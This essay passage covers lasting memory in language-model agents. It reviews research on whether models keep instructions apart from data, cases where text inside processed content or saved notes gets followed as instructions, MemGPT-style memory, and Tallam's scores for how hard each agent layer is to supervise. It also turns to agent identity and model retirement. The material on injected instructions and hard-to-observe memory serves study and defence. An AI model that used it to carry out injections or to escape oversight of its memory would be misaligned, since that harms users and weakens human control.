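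If a model contains someone's data, that data is difficult to erase. Lemley and Cooper think it may be impossible to completely remove information from a trained model, and trying to can damage the model's other abilities. A company can add a filter that stops its chatbot from printing a person's address, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

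## Agents with lasting memory and what makes them the same agent, 2023–2026

A language model's weights usually stay the same once it is in use, so developers who want an assistant to remember its user have to store the information elsewhere. The behavior of an agent built on a language model therefore depends on its weights, the developer's standing instructions, the current context, and any saved notes. The standing instructions always go into the context, and the agent's software adds notes when they seem relevant.

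A translator might use such an agent to run her office. On Monday she tells it that an agency called Harrow never pays on time, and it saves the note "Decline all jobs from Harrow." On Friday she starts a new conversation and pastes in a job offer from Harrow. The software joins the standing instructions, the note and her message into one text, and the model continues that text with a refusal. The weights are the same as on Monday, but the agent now follows a new rule, similar to the short-lived rules of Turing's child machine.

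Even within one conversation, the software has to send the whole history to the model again with every message, then add the reply to that history, as Waites (2026) explains in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*. This is like writing the bit predictor's counts on a card and handing the card back to it before each new bit.

### Telling instructions from data

A model also receives text that it should work on but not follow as instructions. If the translator asks for a French version of a letter that contains the sentence "Please cancel my order", the agent should translate the sentence without canceling any order. But the letter reaches the model in the same stream of text as her request and the saved notes.

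Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They treat the model as a function g with one input for instructions and another for data. Let s be a task, d the data for it, and x an extra request, which they call a probe. The model should carry out the probe if it is among the instructions, but only process it if it is among the data. The separation score is the average difference between the outputs in these two cases:

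separation = average of D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))

Here D measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. A model that only joins its two inputs end to end gets s + x + d both times, so it scores 0.

Nobody can compare the probabilities of all possible answers, so Zverev and colleagues checked for a single word that would show whether the model had carried out an added instruction, called a probe. In one test, the task is to classify a text about a product launch as positive, negative or neutral, and the probe is to give the name for a group of crows. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear in the answer unless the model has carried out the probe. Suppose that the model gives the expected word for 80 of 100 probes when they are among the instructions, and for 60 of those 80 when they are among the data. It has kept instructions and data apart in 20 of the 80 cases, so its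 separation score is 25%. Its utility score, the share of probes that it carries out when it should, is 80%.

On 9,160 such tests, nine models had separation scores between 13% and 73%. The table gives averages for the seven whose weights the researchers could adjust.

| Method | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Better wording of the prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
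| Extra text found by automatic search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Further training almost solved the separation problem but made the models less useful. Better prompt wording raised GPT-4's separation score from 21% to 95% and also increased its utility, though GPT-4 had helped write the tests.

The low scores partly reflect how the researchers set up the tests. They put the instructions in the system prompt, the part of the context reserved for the developer, and the data in the user's message. Developers train models to follow users' requests, so a model that answers a question in the user's message has not clearly made a mistake. Counting words can also mislead, because a model may quote a request without following it, as *SecOPD* (2026) points out.

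*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself to help it separate instructions from data. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which is normally the same wherever the token appears. *ASIDE* takes the numbers for data tokens in pairs and rotates each pair by a right angle, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). After ordinary training on instructions, models with this change scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher on separation than models that had only markers in the text, and were about as useful.

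The rotation resembles the tag bit that marked each word of the EDVAC's memory as code or data. But the EDVAC's circuits would have enforced the tag, while a network only learns to treat rotated tokens differently. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) make the same comparison with von Neumann's machines in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a model can't guarantee the separation of instructions and data if it processes both in one shared representation.

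Someone also has to decide which label each text gets, and a text may need more than one. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an email asking when a company will release its next model. The question is data if the user wants a summary of new emails, but an instruction if the user wants the agent to answer them. Similarly, the translator's note about Harrow is data when she asks for a list of her notes and a rule when Harrow offers her a job.

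A model can stop following even a clear instruction as the conversation grows. Kariyappa and Suh told the model Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and later asked it for a reply in French. It kept to English 62% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when they asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. In tests of rules about the form of an answer, having models check for conflicts before or after answering prevented 81 to 99% of failures.

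The system prompt, the place reserved for the developer's instructions, may carry little authority of its own. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in plain prose or in a data format. Every model followed either instruction at least 94% of the time when it came alone. Compared with having both instructions in the user's message, moving one to the system prompt made the largest Gemma 4 model 45 percentage points more likely to follow it. The move made almost no difference to two models and made three less likely to follow the instruction, one of them by 29 points. All eight models were fairly small by late 2026 standards, and within the Gemma 4 family the effect grew with size.

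Whether a saved note acts as a rule depends on the model, the rest of the context and how far back the competing instructions are, so a list of an agent's notes is not enough to predict which ones it will follow.

### Memory in the terms of an operating system

In 2023, the typical model had a short context. GPT-4 could take about 8,000 tokens at its release, so long conversations did not fit. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) borrowed a solution from operating systems, which can make a computer's main memory seem larger by moving data to a disk and fetching it when a program needs it. In MemGPT, the context serves as main memory, and a searchable database outside the model serves as the disk.

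MemGPT divides the model's context into standing instructions that the model can't edit, a block of important facts that it can edit, and a queue of recent messages.

1. When the context is about 70% full, the software warns the model, which can save important details to the block of facts or the database.
2. When the context is full, the software removes a batch of messages from the queue.
3. It writes a new summary from the removed messages and the previous summary, and puts that at the front of the queue.
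4. The removed messages stay in the database, where the model can search for them.

The comparison with a computer shows that a model can use a saved fact only after something has brought it into the context. Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about details from five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% when it could search the full record through MemGPT. Later models are much stronger and accept far longer contexts, but no model can recover a detail from a summary that omits it.

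*MemOS* (2025) extends the comparison to scheduling and access permissions for an agent's memories. But the terms also suggest guarantees that such systems don't provide. When an ordinary program reads an address, the operating system returns exactly what the program stored there, even if the data were moved to disk in the meantime. MemGPT's model has to select what to save, detect later that something is missing, and generate the right search terms. If the translator once mentioned that a client is deaf and the summary leaves this out, the model may suggest a phone call without searching.

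Repeated summaries make the problem worse, because each one draws on the last. If a detail has an 80% chance of surviving each summary, its chance of surviving five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Stories lost details in much the same way when people passed them along a chain. Waites gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The summaries may keep the sport and drop the gambling, so the chatbot has no reason to refuse when the person asks for betting tips. Waites proposes pinning important passages, which means copying them word for word into every shortened context.

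An agent may also be unable to tell that its memory has changed. Waites had a second model replace an agent's context with a summary, reducing 3,404 tokens to 541, and then asked the agent whether this had ever happened to it. The agent said no. It described the summary accurately, but said it was a briefing the system had provided at the start of the conversation. People often know that they have forgotten something, but this agent had no sign of the loss until the software added a line to its context saying how many times it had shortened the context. The agent then answered correctly.

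The term "read-only" is misleading in a different way. It means that the model can't rewrite its standing instructions, just as a program can't write to protected memory. An ordinary processor can also prevent anything in memory marked as data from running as code. MemGPT has no comparable protection against a saved note acting as an instruction, because it joins all three parts of the context into one string before the model reads it.

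### Five layers that can change

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent into five layers according to how they change. The first is pretraining on large amounts of text, which produces the initial weights. The second is further training, which gives the model its usual manner and its limits. The third is the agent's self-description, a file describing what kind of assistant it should be, which some agents can edit. The fourth is its saved memory, and the fifth is any changes to the weights after release. Tallam remarks that editing the self-description changes the agent's instruction, while editing the weights changes what interprets it.

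Tallam also proposes a score for how hard each layer is to supervise:

difficulty = speed of change × effect on behaviour × (1 − ease of reversal) / (ease of observation + 0.05)

The values in the table are Tallam's illustrations, not measurements.

| Layer | Speed of change | Effect on behaviour | Ease of reversal | Ease of observation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
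| Further training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Later weight changes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-description changes fastest but is easy to supervise, because anyone can read it and restore an old version. A reviewer can read the saved memories too, but can't easily tell how much they will affect the agent's decisions.

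The order of the layers depends heavily on the chosen values. Tallam gives later weight changes only 0.10 for ease of reversal, but a developer who has kept the old weights can restore them exactly. If that value were 0.90 instead, the layer's difficulty would fall from 0.90 to 0.10, well below that of memory. A low value makes sense only if nobody kept a copy of the old weights, or if the new weights have already affected other layers.

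Tallam tested the second possibility for the self-description. Tallam first gave an agent running on gpt-4.1-mini a description with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam then replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories from a user who also wanted speed, and restored the original description while keeping the memories. A second model rated the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to approve a contract with a vague clause. The decisive style scored as follows on a scale from 1 to 7.

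| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The style had risen by 5.0 points and stayed 3.4 points above its starting level, so 68% of the change remained. Tallam takes this as evidence that an agent's visible description can return to normal before its behaviour does.

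Tallam acknowledges that the experiment was small, with one model and five problems. It also had no comparison agent that kept the careful description throughout. Because the user had explicitly asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness, such an agent might have saved the same request and become just as decisive. The result therefore doesn't show that the decisive description had a lasting effect. It does show that saved notes can outweigh the standing description of what the agent should be like, and that someone who read only the description would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

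### Two instances exchange their notes

Suppose the translator works in Leeds and a beekeeper in York uses another instance of the same model. Both instances have the same weights, software and standing instructions, and each has saved a year of notes. A technician then swaps the two sets of notes while neither instance is in a conversation.

The next morning Harrow offers the translator another job. The Leeds instance no longer has the note about Harrow, so it drafts an acceptance and may ask about the hives. The York instance would have refused. Apart from randomness in word choice, each instance's next answer can be predicted from the weights, the software, the standing instructions, its current notes and the new message, regardless of which notes it had yesterday.

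In the wide sense, an agent's source code includes its notes, so after the swap each computer runs what the other ran yesterday. In the narrow sense, source code is only the developer's program, which has always been the same on both computers. The swap doesn't change that program, although it reverses what the two agents do.

Predicting the next month takes more information. The translator will keep writing to Leeds, and her messages will add new notes to those about bees. Some old notes will also be wrong in their new place. "The invoices are on this computer" was true in Leeds but is false in York because "this computer" now refers to a different machine, just as "I" does in each copy of Skalse's selfish agent.

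The history matters again when something goes wrong. Suppose the Leeds instance sent a client the same invoice twice in March and noted it. After the swap, the York instance will report that it sent the invoices, and the Leeds instance will have no record of them. Only a log of what each computer did can show where the mistake happened.

These facts don't settle which agent is which. The translator would probably say that her assistant is now in York and ask for it back, while someone investigating the invoices would start with the computer in Leeds. Kosoy's suggestion that an agent should define itself by its origin doesn't help, because the same developer built both agents.

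### Programs, threads and memories

The philosopher Susan Schneider, writing in the magazine Nautilus, distinguishes a particular AI from the type of program it runs, just as a particular car differs from its model. She argues that an android in *Star Trek* who uploads his mind to a ship's computer when he is about to be destroyed doesn't survive. This is because the computer runs another instance of the same type, and an individual's survival depends on the particular instance.

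She argues that a program is abstract, like an equation. It has no location and causes nothing, although a written copy of it has a location. Minds exist in time and cause things, so a mind can't be a program. If she is right, the android's survival requires more than the survival of his type, and the agents in Leeds and York were two individuals even before they had any notes. On her view, they presumably stay where they are after the swap, each with the other's memories.

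The argument shows that an individual mind is not a type of program, but it doesn't show that an individual can't move between machines. A particular game of chess isn't abstract either, since it starts at a certain time and one player wins it, yet the players can note the position and finish on another board. Schneider needs a further reason to think that minds differ from games in this respect, especially since she allows that the android could survive having all his parts replaced one by one.

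The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a person talking to a chatbot is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers takes this entity to be a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the step before. In Congdon's account, Chalmers reaches this view by ruling out three other candidates. He rejects the weights because they are only numbers until a machine uses them. He rejects a particular machine because it serves many people at once and successive messages may go to different machines. He also rejects one model running across several machines, because a company can change models during a conversation without seeming to replace the conversation partner.

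Congdon objects that a thread can continue when nothing else about the partner does. A user can tell a friendly assistant to behave as a Python interpreter and output only code. The conversation history still carries over, so by Chalmers's criterion the partner is the same, but its apparent beliefs and manner are gone. This objection is serious if the partner is supposed to have a character. Chalmers could reply that people also play roles without becoming someone else. That reply is stronger if the assistant returns to its old manner when asked, which it can do only while the context still shows what that manner was.

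In the definition that Congdon quotes, each step receives the history of the conversation, but the translator's agent starts a new conversation with a few notes and none of the old messages. If that breaks the thread, she has talked to hundreds of short-lived partners in a year, and the swap moved none of them. If notes are enough to continue the thread, her assistant is in York, but someone has to decide how much a summary can leave out before the thread ends.

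Chalmers sympathises with psychological-continuity views, on which a person survives as long as the right connections of memory, desire and character link later stages of that person to earlier ones. These views explain why the translator wants her notes back and not her computer. But much of what such a view might count as an agent's character is in the weights, which the two instances share. The swap exchanged their memories and their habits towards particular people, but did not change their general knowledge and skills. It is therefore unclear whether the agents changed places or each stayed where it was and acquired false memories.

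Copying causes more trouble than swapping. Suppose the technician copies the translator's notes to York and leaves the originals in Leeds. Both instances are now equally continuous with yesterday's assistant, but they can't both be identical to it, because they are not identical to each other. A defender of the view could say that an agent survives only if it has no rival, but then the survival of the assistant in Leeds would depend on whether somebody had copied a file to York.

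A better reply is that both copies continue the old assistant, so we can stop asking which is the original. The translator can go on working with either. This fits software, where people often make two versions from one and let them develop separately. But accepting this reply means giving up the view's original aim, which was to explain when a later agent is the same one as an earlier agent.

### What a retired model's weights preserve

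These distinctions matter when a company withdraws a model. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to keep a report on each. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

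A company can store a model's weights without keeping the model available to users. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic made an exception and kept Opus 3 in use because of its popularity, but has made no similar commitment for future models. On Schneider's view, stored weights preserve what one needs to make new instances of a type, but no individual survives in them.

The weights also don't contain the translator's year of notes. If the model behind her assistant were retired and later restored, anyone with the weights and suitable software could start an assistant with the same general abilities. But it would accept the next job from Harrow unless she or the company that ran the agent had also kept the notes.
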